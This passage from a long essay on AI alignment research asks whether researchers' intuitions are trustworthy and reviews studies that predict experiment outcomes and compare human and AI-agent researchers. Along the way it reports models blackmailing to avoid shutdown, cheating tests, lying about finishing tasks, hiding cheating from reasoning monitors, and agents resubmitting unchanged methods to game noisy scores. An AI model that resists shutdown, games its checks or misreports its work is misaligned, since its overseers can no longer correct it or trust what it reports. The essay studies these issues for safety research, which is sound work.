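| Ten separate assumptions | 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025 | about 0.06% |
| One shared assumption | 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101 | about 2.5% |

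The individual studies are equally good in both rows, but the remaining risk is almost 40 times higher when they share an assumption. Ten studies that share an assumption reduce the risk slightly less than four independent ones would. Running a thousand more of the same kind would barely help, because the risk can't fall below about 2.4 percent until someone tests the assumption.

Intuition seems especially likely to go wrong here, because redundant evidence still makes people more confident. Ten studies that agree because they share a flaw feel just as reassuring as ten that agree because the model is safe. Formal methods might do better, and Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian networks, which engineers can use to model how pieces of evidence depend on one another. But people have to specify those dependencies, and they may not know about every shared assumption. The dependencies can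 also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would stop being good evidence at once.

### Intuitions from computer security

The worry about missing feedback predates the institute's paper. In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In the public discussion afterward, Ngo wrote that people in almost every field make progress by working through many concrete problems until they have very good intuitions about them. He thought this was hard to do in alignment because researchers get no signal that they are heading in the right direction. He added that Yudkowsky's intuitions about why proposals fail, if correct, would be important training data for everyone else. The person he was replying to agreed, and wanted Yudkowsky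 to explain where the intuitions came from so that others could evaluate them. The neonatal nurses' interviewers also tried to find out what lay behind experts' intuitions, but they could check the cues against blood tests.

One possible source is computer security, where attackers often show experts that they were wrong. Yudkowsky described the field's way of thinking in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. An ordinarily careful programmer tries to protect a computer's password file by blocking every route an attacker might take to it. Someone with a security mindset is bothered by having to assume that nobody can read the file, and looks for a way to check passwords without storing them.

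Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that there is little reason to expect intuitions from security to predict which alignment research will succeed or how hard it will be. Machine learning, in his view, is a strange field of its own. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of a language model and lose little performance, but swapping a computer's processor with its hard drive would break the computer. Engineers can also combine the effects of separate training runs by addition, and making a model bigger often makes it more robust.

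Pope's other argument was that security experts face intelligent opponents and people who train models mostly don't. Attackers will study a defense that blocks 99 percent of new attacks and soon get around it, but if a training method produces good values 99 percent of the time, the training process doesn't search for the other 1 percent. Critics answered that training is a search for whatever scores well, and may produce a model that thinks about how to defeat its overseers. Pope accepted that such a model would be an adversary, but he thought researchers should aim to avoid creating one, and he expected this to be much easier than Yudkowsky did.

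Whether security intuitions apply to alignment depends partly on how likely training is to produce an adversary, which experience in computer security can't settle. A security expert who moves into alignment may be a good example of fractionated expertise, because they have real skill in security and feel just as skilled in alignment, where their judgment is untested. Kahneman and Klein take experts' alarms seriously, which is some reason to listen anyway. But an expert's alarm is informative only if some proposals wouldn't trigger it, and someone who expects every proposal to fail hasn't shown that any wouldn't.

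The habit of looking for the assumption that everything depends on is useful whether or not security experts' forecasts are accurate. In the example of the ten studies, it would lead researchers to the one thing that needs testing.

### How much current models can teach

An obvious reply, which Bowkis and colleagues raise themselves, is that science has progressed even though scientists have often had poor judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Repeated testing corrected the error. But physicists lost only time by being wrong about the aether, while people who wrongly believe a powerful model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

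Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful because he divides research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some work by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but experiments or mathematics constrain the answers. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His main examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where he considers humanity's record fairly weak.

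Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the middle category. For example, Baker and colleagues found that penalizing a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can hide its cheating without removing it. People might disagree about how to explain such a result, but they can test the predictions each explanation makes. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists and physicists, because they can examine a model's behavior and internals closely and run experiments at computer speed.

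His categories also allow for change. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test it. Likewise, ideas about deceptive AI that people could once only argue about became partly testable as models improved, so what Ngo wrote in 2021 was probably truer then than it is now. The change fits Chan's account of the field's turn toward experiments.

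Some critics object that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over. Carlsmith answers that evidence can support predictions about untested situations. Before he hands his friend Bob a butcher knife, for example, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. The general point is fair, but Bob's behavior is easier to predict than a superintelligence's. People have handed one another knives countless times, so we know a lot about what people like Bob do with them. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems that had a real chance to take over. Carlsmith accepts that the situation is new, but asks critics to explain why the novelty should matter so much.

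Carlsmith and the institute's researchers agree more about overall safety assessments than about alignment research as a whole. He writes that any adequate case for a model's safety is at least partly conceptual, since someone has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Even on the optimistic account, this is the kind of judgment on which people have the weakest record.

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* gives the best evidence that current models supply useful feedback. It describes automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave in a made-up scenario and another judges the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025. Some earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training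 data aimed at the problem, and the blackmail rate was essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward.

Earlier in 2025, Leike was also nervous enough about models trained heavily by reinforcement learning to write an internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well." This kind of correction can train judgment, and it came within months. It also suggests that an experienced researcher's worry was wrong, at least so far, though much of the evidence against it came from proxies.

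One reader asked whether Anthropic might be treating the symptoms of misalignment and missing the cause. Leike answered that he would be skeptical if automated auditing were the only evidence, but that he also had other tests, tools for examining models' internals, researchers' own investigations and the experience of millions of users. User experience is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on models behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere. But nearly all of this evidence depends on people being able to read and understand what models produce. Leike says this is why alignment is still "on easy mode", and he thinks many current methods won't work the same way once people can no longer understand the output.

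Experienced people also disagree about the models already in use. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), finds that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often seem much more misaligned in use than Anthropic's reports would lead him to expect. They may be looking at different things, since Greenblatt is concerned with models that barely try or try to appear successful when their work is hard to check. Still, if a model's daily users can't agree on how aligned it is, its observable behavior isn't giving them the unequivocal feedback Kahneman and Klein had in mind.

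Some misbehavior is obvious, however. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from April 2026 that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of samples. They use these figures to show that AI models make errors when they do research. But the figures also show that people can catch a good deal of bad behavior before it does much harm, which seems to contradict the claim that alignment has no safe feedback at all. The narrower claim that safe feedback runs out as models become harder to understand and more dangerous to test still holds.

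### Trust that varies by task

If the narrower claim is right, colleagues should trust a researcher's intuition about some tasks and not others. Researchers who follow a routine like Perez's get plenty of feedback on small experiments. They get little feedback on what a proxy means for a more powerful model, and almost no timely feedback on overall safety assessments.

"Hard to verify" is too broad a label for deciding whom to trust. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader of the post found it especially important to separate tasks that are only expensive to verify from the rest. A researcher can get feedback on an expensive task by paying for it, perhaps by funding a few rejected projects to see how they turn out, but no amount of money would provide safe feedback on whether a superintelligence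 will stay loyal.

The case for trust, the case against and the intermediate view part on four points:

| | Case for trust | Case against | Trust by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular outcomes | Patterns recur from one experiment to the next | Proxies may have no stable link to what a powerful model does | Experiments may be regular even if that link isn't |
| Learned skill | Cheap experiments and good mentors build it | Practice may teach people to predict proxies and please reviewers | Skill exists only where results could have corrected it |
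| Agreement and confidence | Good mentors' shared opinions can stand in for slow results | Both may come from shared assumptions | They count only where the judges have a good record |
| New models | Researchers can update their intuition by working with each generation | It may fail suddenly, just when mistakes cost most | It needs fresh checks after each large change |

The disagreement about new models depends partly on how smoothly AI progresses. Griffin lists this among the unresolved questions, along with how much researchers can learn about superhuman systems from today's experiments. Leike expects progress to look fairly continuous, which would let researchers adjust their methods as they go. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 overview, is less reassuring. It says that alignment has improved along with capabilities, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

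Smooth progress in models may not be enough to keep reviewers' intuition reliable, because the research itself is changing too. Experienced reviewers learned to spot bad work by reading papers and code that people wrote. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. This mistake is easy to catch once someone points it out, but developers also train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Reviewers' sense of whether research is sound could therefore become less reliable even as the research appears to improve.

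## Whether experiment results follow patterns that can be learned

Of the four disagreements, the one about whether outcomes are regular is the easiest to test with data. Kahneman and Klein's first condition requires only that some cues go with outcomes, regardless of who or what finds them, so any predictor can be used to test it. The predictor gets descriptions of experiments with the results removed, and its predictions are compared with what happened. If it beats guessing on experiments it has never seen, the descriptions contain valid cues. If researchers do no better than guessing on the same experiments, the problem is what they have learned, because the environment does have patterns.

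This avoids the 2009 paper's circular reasoning about why political forecasters failed. But the test can only confirm that cues exist, not rule them out, because a predictor that fails may just be a poor one. A machine may also use cues too faint for people to learn, like those that let Meehl's formulas beat clinicians, so its success doesn't prove that people could do as well.

### Picking the better of two ideas

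*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and language models could predict which of two methods won on more benchmarks, or standard tests. Each pair of methods came from a single AI conference paper that had compared them on at least three benchmarks. The predictors read the research goal and a summary of each method. One pair, for example, was two ways to jailbreak a model, or get it to break its own rules.

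The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs and connected it to a tool that searched older papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's training data ended, so that the answer couldn't be in that data. It picked the winner 77 percent of the time. With so many pairs, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who study language models, five for each of five topics: alignment, reasoning, agents, long inputs and efficient models. About two thirds had published on their topic, and the rest had read widely about it. Together they judged 45 pairs from the test set, spending about nine minutes on each judgment.

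| Predictor | Pairs right, of 45 | Share right | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 34% to 64% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | 46% to 74% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 system | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 78% |

The ranges are wide because 45 pairs is a small sample. For the majority vote, the standard error is √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45), or about 0.075, and the range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The result is therefore consistent with guessing, but also with modest skill. A panel with a true accuracy of 60 percent would score 22 or lower a bit less than one time in ten. The system's lead of seven pairs could also be luck.

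The best experts' score of 60 percent is no evidence of skill. Wen and colleagues identified the best expert on each topic from scores on these same pairs, and call the result a ceiling. Each topic had nine pairs on average. If five people guessed on nine pairs by flipping coins, the top scorer would get about 69 percent right on average.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the experts, who might have done better on ordinary pairs. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as challenging, and their system did much worse on them than on the full test set. The study also can't show whether alignment results are harder to predict than others, because it had at most 12 pairs about alignment.

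Models that hadn't trained on past pairs did poorly too. GPT-4.1 scored about 51 percent, and other leading models of the time did little better. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but they showed the models each pair in both orders and marked a model wrong unless it chose the same idea both times. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, put random guessing at 25 percent under this kind of rule. The untrained models may therefore have had some skill that they applied inconsistently, as Goldberg's clinicians did. The experts answered only once per pair, so guessing would have scored 50 percent for them.

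The large test is stronger evidence than the small one. A system that is right on 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs has found real cues, so a lack of patterns in the outcomes can't explain the experts' result. The system had also practiced on 6,000 pairs with the winner marked, more than a researcher who finishes a few projects a year will ever see. But the training pairs weren't enough by themselves. When Wen and colleagues trained the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs, it reached only 53.7 percent, and they suspect that it lacked both reasoning ability and knowledge of recent research.

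### Publication and the lure of complexity

Some of this regularity may come from how research gets published. Researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so the method a paper proposes usually wins its comparisons. A system could score well by learning to recognize which summary describes the new method, without knowing anything about why methods work.

Wen and colleagues checked for shortcuts like this. Their system was about equally accurate whether the newer idea had won or lost. It slightly favored ideas with longer descriptions, and attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect. The team also had a language model suggest hundreds of other features the system might rely on, and kept 289 they could test. On average, the system was right 81 percent of the time when such a feature favored the winner and 68.5 percent when it favored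 the loser, which is still better than guessing.

People seem to be more easily fooled by mathematics than the system is. Wen and colleagues report that when the more mathematically complex idea in a pair had lost, the experts were often misled and the system was not. Chan's team may have made a similar mistake with Bayesian neural networks. Researchers could even learn this mistake from the literature, because published papers full of mathematics mostly report successes, so a diligent reader would repeatedly see complexity and success together.

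In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) largely avoided the publication problem by using programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine learning tasks. They formed 18,438 pairs of programs and asked models which program in each pair would score higher. Without training on past outcomes, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8 percent. A rule that always chose the more complex program was right 50.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

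Zheng and colleagues also found that the model's accuracy rose from 56.7 percent when it saw only the task and the code to 61.3 percent when it also read a description of the data. A description of the wrong data didn't help. Some of the useful cues therefore lie in how well a method suits the data, which an experienced researcher might claim to sense.

In the cleanest check on publication bias, which was much smaller, Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 comparisons involving ideas that had never been made public. Researchers had spent about 100 hours carrying out each idea. The system was right on 21 comparisons (63.6 percent), which is promising, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 47 to 80 percent.

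The patterns also seem to be partly specific to each field. Mule and colleagues took 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and trained a small model on most of them. It scored 77.1 percent on the held-out pairs, against 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without such training. A differently trained version scored 67.5 percent on Wen and colleagues' test pairs. But on leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, none of the trained versions reached 50 percent. Their scores were still well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and those pairs included more near-ties, but a model that had learned general principles of good research should have scored higher.

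One version sometimes justified its choice by saying that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Recency is a valid cue because newer methods do tend to win, but it is little help in choosing between two new ideas.

### Predicting the size of an effect

Researchers usually want to know how much a change will help as well as whether it will. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can predict the size of the effect. Three models first proposed 288 changes to working programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts public machine learning contests. The tasks included spotting toxic comments and identifying dog breeds. The researchers asked the three models to make half of the changes improve the score and the other half worsen it while still looking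 reasonable. Five models then read each program, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Excluding failed runs and unusable answers left 269 changes.

The team used R² to measure how closely predictions tracked results. R² is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they line up perfectly. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, so its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. It got the direction of the change right 82 percent of the time. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 and got the direction right 69 percent of the time.

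Opus 5.5 predicted the effect of one change closely and got the direction of another wrong. In a task to predict which online requests for free pizza succeed, one proposed change added a column showing whether the giver's username was known. This presumably reveals the answer, since a request has a giver only if someone sent a pizza. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. In the dog breed task, it predicted that a stronger penalty on large weights in the starting classifier would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

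Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large effects. When the true improvement was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Any sensible forecaster with incomplete information will underestimate large effects, because the largest results are partly luck that no one could foresee, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the models forecast badly. Someone who acts on the predictions needs to know instead how large the real effect tends to be for a given prediction.

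In the published figures, the slope of predictions on results was 0.61 for Opus 5.5. In simple regression, multiplying this slope by the slope of results on predictions gives R², so the second slope is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8. When the model predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the real gain averaged about 0.8, so by this measure its predictions were slightly too extreme. People who guess Julie's grades from her early reading make a larger error of the same kind because they don't allow for luck at all.

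Even imperfect predictions can be useful for choosing experiments. Bansal and colleagues use a simple statistical model to estimate that running the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would, on average, give about 70 percent of the gain from the best available idea.

Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on a tabular data task to 0.02 on a leaf classification task. Like long-range political forecasting, "machine learning experiments" is probably too broad a category to have a single level of validity.

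The study has no human baseline, so it shows that outcomes have patterns but not whether researchers know them. All eight tasks were small, and the team ran each change only once, so some of the unexplained half is random variation between runs. The mixture of changes may also have made prediction easier, because some were plausible improvements and others were meant to do harm. A researcher choosing among ideas that all seem promising has to make finer distinctions.

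What Bansal and colleagues call intuition isn't intuition in Kahneman and Klein's sense, because the models could reason at length before answering. At its lowest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5's R² fell to 0.35. Wen and colleagues' system came closer to that sense. It did best when they trained it only on which idea had won, and its accuracy dropped to about 48 percent when they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering. Like the neonatal nurses, it had learned cues from outcomes and couldn't explain them. Research outcomes therefore seem to have patterns that a predictor can use either by reasoning or by recognizing cues. But a trained model that predicts without giving reasons shows only that such recognition is possible, not that people have it.

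### What past results add

Bansal and colleagues' models had no record of earlier changes to learn from. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much such a record helps. They gathered 2,653 experiments on how to train and run AI models, covering nine research setups. Claude Opus 5 then ranked untested changes by how much they would help. In the five setups where the team tried this, the rank correlation between its predictions and the results averaged 0.51 when it had no past experiments to consult, and 0.77 when it could read earlier ones from the same setup. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean no relationship.)

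Ridge regression, a simple and standard way to fit a formula to data, captured much of the same pattern, averaging about 0.60 when given the same past experiments. This makes it harder to attribute the pattern to a language model having read about similar experiments.

A researcher could see as many past experiments as the model did. In one setup, 320 experiments raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.90, and a researcher who follows Perez's routine might see that many overnight results in about 16 months. In another setup, 34 experiments raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. People won't remember hundreds of experiments as completely as a model that can reread them all before each prediction, but these results support the claim that there is something to learn from practice on small experiments.

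Wang and colleagues also show how experience from one setup can mislead in another. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a method that predicts from the most similar past experiments predicted a gain. But the new setup already used Muon, and the change made the results worse, as Opus 5 had predicted without seeing any past experiments. A researcher who had seen Muon work in several other projects could easily make the same mistake as the similarity-based method.

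Language models predicted results in unfamiliar setups better than ridge regression did. With records only from other setups, Opus 5's average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, while ridge regression's was 0.25. So some patterns carry over, but a predictor has to account for what is different about the new setup.

### How much is luck

Poor predictions can also come from noise that skill can't remove. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares models with human experts at directing experiments, measured this noise in a separate test. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments that people and models had proposed during the main study. For each prediction, the model saw the task, the new experiment, and earlier experiments from the same project with their scores.

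Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction's error by how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Always predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. To estimate the noise, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each with different random starting points. Because of this noise, even someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would have had an error of at least 0.211.

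About a third of the error from predicting no change was therefore unavoidable. A better predictor could, at least in principle, remove the rest. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models had already closed half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts their error at about 0.41. Luck limits how accurate predictions can be, as it does in poker, but there is still a lot that a predictor can learn.

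Alignment experiments may be noisier than the tasks Jaffe and Sherburn used, which they deliberately chose to be easy to verify, with quick scoring and little random variation. They also gave the models earlier scores from the same project, which helps more than a written description alone. They didn't ask people to make these predictions, so the test measures how predictable the experiments were, not how well researchers could predict them.

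### Regularity in alignment experiments

Almost all of this evidence comes from general AI research. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant test for alignment. Researchers normally find out only after training whether a narrow flaw in the data has caused emergent misalignment, and the paper tests whether this can be predicted from the data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on 32 small datasets and checked for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A forecaster had to estimate the probability that training a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given failure.

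Leading models did badly when simply asked for a forecast, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65 for area under the curve, where guessing scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues' forecaster reached 0.80. In their method, an AI agent first inspects the dataset. A model then rates how coherently the data push toward the failure in question and how strongly they push toward misbehavior of any kind. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often that failure appeared after earlier training runs and how often the model being trained showed it beforehand.

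The formula mainly improved calibration. When the team gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers without the formula, it scored 0.785, almost as high, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Goldberg's clinicians also used the right cues less well than a formula did.

This result also bears on whether judgment can keep up with new models. Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets that weren't used to fit it, so at least some of the pattern carried over. But part of the task was easy, because the team had written some of the datasets to cause particular failures and others to be harmless, and had mixed bad examples into several more. A forecaster that could tell bad data from good would already have much of what it needed to predict the results. The tests also covered only one kind of training, on about 1,000 examples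 at a time.

We have little direct evidence about how well people predict alignment results. According to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers and AI models often failed to predict the results of six AI safety experiments. Six experiments are too few to show whether the predictors lacked good cues or overlooked them.

The LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* measures how predictable researchers' choices of experiment are, rather than whether the results follow patterns. It gave models the main finding of an alignment paper and asked them to propose the follow-up experiments that the paper went on to report. Together, the models proposed all eight follow-ups for one paper but only two of seven for another. A model received full credit for naming the right experiment even if it predicted the opposite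 result. Researchers' choices could be highly predictable even if the results of their experiments followed no pattern.

There is good evidence that results are regular enough to predict which of two methods will score higher on familiar benchmarks, whether a small change will raise or lower a score, and how changes rank within a single training setup. Predictions of an effect's exact size, or of results in unfamiliar setups, are less reliable. Chen and colleagues extend this evidence to one kind of alignment result, whether certain training data will make a model choose more bad answers on a multiple-choice test.

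But a model can score better on a test without being clearly better aligned, as Chen and colleagues' own follow-up shows. They used their forecaster to remove suspicious examples from real training data, and the resulting models usually gave fewer bad answers to multiple-choice questions. When an automated auditor questioned one of the models in longer, open-ended conversations, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

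The probe doesn't work for overall safety assessments, because it needs a large set of past cases with known outcomes, and nobody has a list of which powerful models were secretly scheming. The cues may exist, but no one can yet check whether a person or a machine has found them.

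## How researchers' own ideas fare when they are tried

Small experiments often have predictable results, so researchers can learn from running many of them. To find out whether they have learned, someone has to try their ideas. A few recent studies did this, but they didn't all test the same skill. In a one-shot judgment, a researcher predicts a result or proposes a method without seeing any results or being able to revise. In iterated judgment, the researcher sees each experiment's result before choosing the next experiment. Most real projects depend on iterated judgment, which is also what Perez's routine mostly trains. But a colleague who asks in a meeting whether an idea will work is asking for a one-shot judgment.

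### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out someone else's research ideas about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers about their results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method.

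Experts had rated every idea from 1 to 10 in an earlier study. Once the projects were finished, a new panel of 58 experts rated the projects on the same scales, without knowing whether a person or a machine had proposed each idea.

| | Rating of the idea | Rating of the finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Excitement, human ideas | 4.40 | 4.48 |
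| Excitement, AI ideas | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The first panel expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ones, but the AI ideas ended up with lower scores on every scale. With only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance, but the fall in the AI ideas' ratings was too large to be.

On average, the expected and actual effectiveness of the human ideas almost match, but raters can be wrong about nearly every idea and still get the average right if their errors cancel out. When Si and colleagues compared the ratings idea by idea, the correlation between the two panels was weak in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so ideas that excited the first panel more tended to excite the second panel less.

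The true relationship is probably stronger than these correlations suggest, because both sets of ratings are noisy. An observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of ratings. If both reliabilities were 0.5, even a true correlation of 1 would appear as 0.5. The second set of ratings also consists of opinions, though better-informed ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) highlights one of the study's explanations for the gap, that reviewers of a finished project look at its results, while reviewers of an idea often speculate. Seeing real experiments also makes reviewers more demanding, which may be why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall.

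These findings count against Olah's first exercise, which uses a mentor's ratings of ideas as a substitute for trying them, though a mentor who knows the topic well may do better than a panel of reviewers. Only six of the 43 projects were about safety, so ratings of alignment ideas could be better or worse at predicting results.

The raters had trouble judging AI ideas, which also fits the worry that reviewers who learned from people's work will misjudge AI work. A language model may write a proposal that looks promising but lacks the substance that promising-looking proposals usually have.

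### Proposals for fixing known alignment failures

The closest test of alignment researchers' own ideas is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the study behind Anthropic's August post about AI agents that worked on one alignment failure at a time. For comparison with the agents, the team recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures in the study, such as deception, sycophancy or vulnerability to jailbreaks.

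Each researcher chose the failure they were most confident they could fix, and had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method. They knew which benchmarks the team would use. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. The team then trained small open models using the 30 proposed methods, testing each idea with three random seeds. The researchers couldn't revise anything after seeing a result.

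The scoring rule was strict. For each benchmark, the team calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

For example, a method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.7 closed 0.1 of the remaining 0.4, or 25 percent of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, calculated by multiplying the n shares together and taking the nth root. If a method made no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score was zero. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, although its arithmetic mean was 40 percent.

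A method can have a low overall score even if it helped on one benchmark. In one of the agents' own runs on sycophancy, where the team allowed only a simple kind of training on public data, the best method closed 41 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 1.5 percent on another, for an overall score of 6 percent.

The team also checked whether a method had made the model less capable by testing each trained model on general knowledge, grade-school math and following instructions. A method failed, and scored zero, if the 95 percent confidence interval on any test fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so a method that failed had probably done serious damage. Methods that passed could still have done some damage. The agents' winning methods made models worse at following instructions for all ten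 failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures. On only four of the seven did any idea pass the capability check and score above zero. The paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives the scores:

| Failure | Human ideas | Best human score | Agents' best score | Hours until agents beat the best human idea |
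|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | at least 51% | 82% | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | at least 2% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 0% | 41% | 3.5 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0.0 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 |

(Prompt injection means hiding instructions in the material a model reads, and reward hacking means exploiting a flawed measure of success. The power seeking idea closed 23 percent of the gap on safety but failed the capability check, and the 3.5 hours is the time the agents took to beat that 23 percent.)

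None of the ideas for power seeking, reward hacking or social bias succeeded, so at least 10 of the 30 ideas scored zero. At least one idea for each of the other four problems scored above zero, so between 4 and 20 ideas succeeded. Even 20 successes would mean that a third of the ideas failed on problems the researchers had picked because they felt confident about them.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, human researchers working on deception closed 20 percent of the gap and automated researchers closed 85 percent. The human figure is the average of all six ideas, but the agents' figure is an average of only their best ones. The best human idea did far better than 20 percent. If it closed 51 percent, the other five averaged about 14. Results varied a lot among the people who worked on deception, and the average doesn't show that one person's judgment would have been worth following.

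### First guesses compared with first guesses

The agents had a large advantage over the researchers because they could learn from results. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results as they went. They read a survey of earlier methods, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. Their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

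Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't iterate. They also warn that the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upward. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the highest score would still average about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. For the best of seven ideas, the figure is about 1.35. Some of the agents seem to have tried to exploit this noise. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the team confirmed, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score. The 28 researchers may also not represent the best in the field, since people at leading laboratories have more time, resources and incentive to develop strong ideas.

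The time the agents took allows a fairer comparison, because it shows how good their early attempts were. On jailbreaks they needed 14.5 hours to beat the best of seven human ideas. They tried 152 methods in all, so if they worked at an even pace for the full 48 hours, the best human idea outscored about their first 46. By the same estimate, the best human idea for deception outscored about their first 33. (If the agents stopped early, these numbers would be higher.)

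All five of the researchers' ideas for reward hacking scored zero, but the agents scored above zero almost immediately, which suggests the researchers missed something fairly easy to find. All four of the researchers' ideas for social bias failed too, but the agents also had nothing above zero for 6.7 hours. This suggests the problem was harder, so the failures are only weak evidence of poor human judgment.

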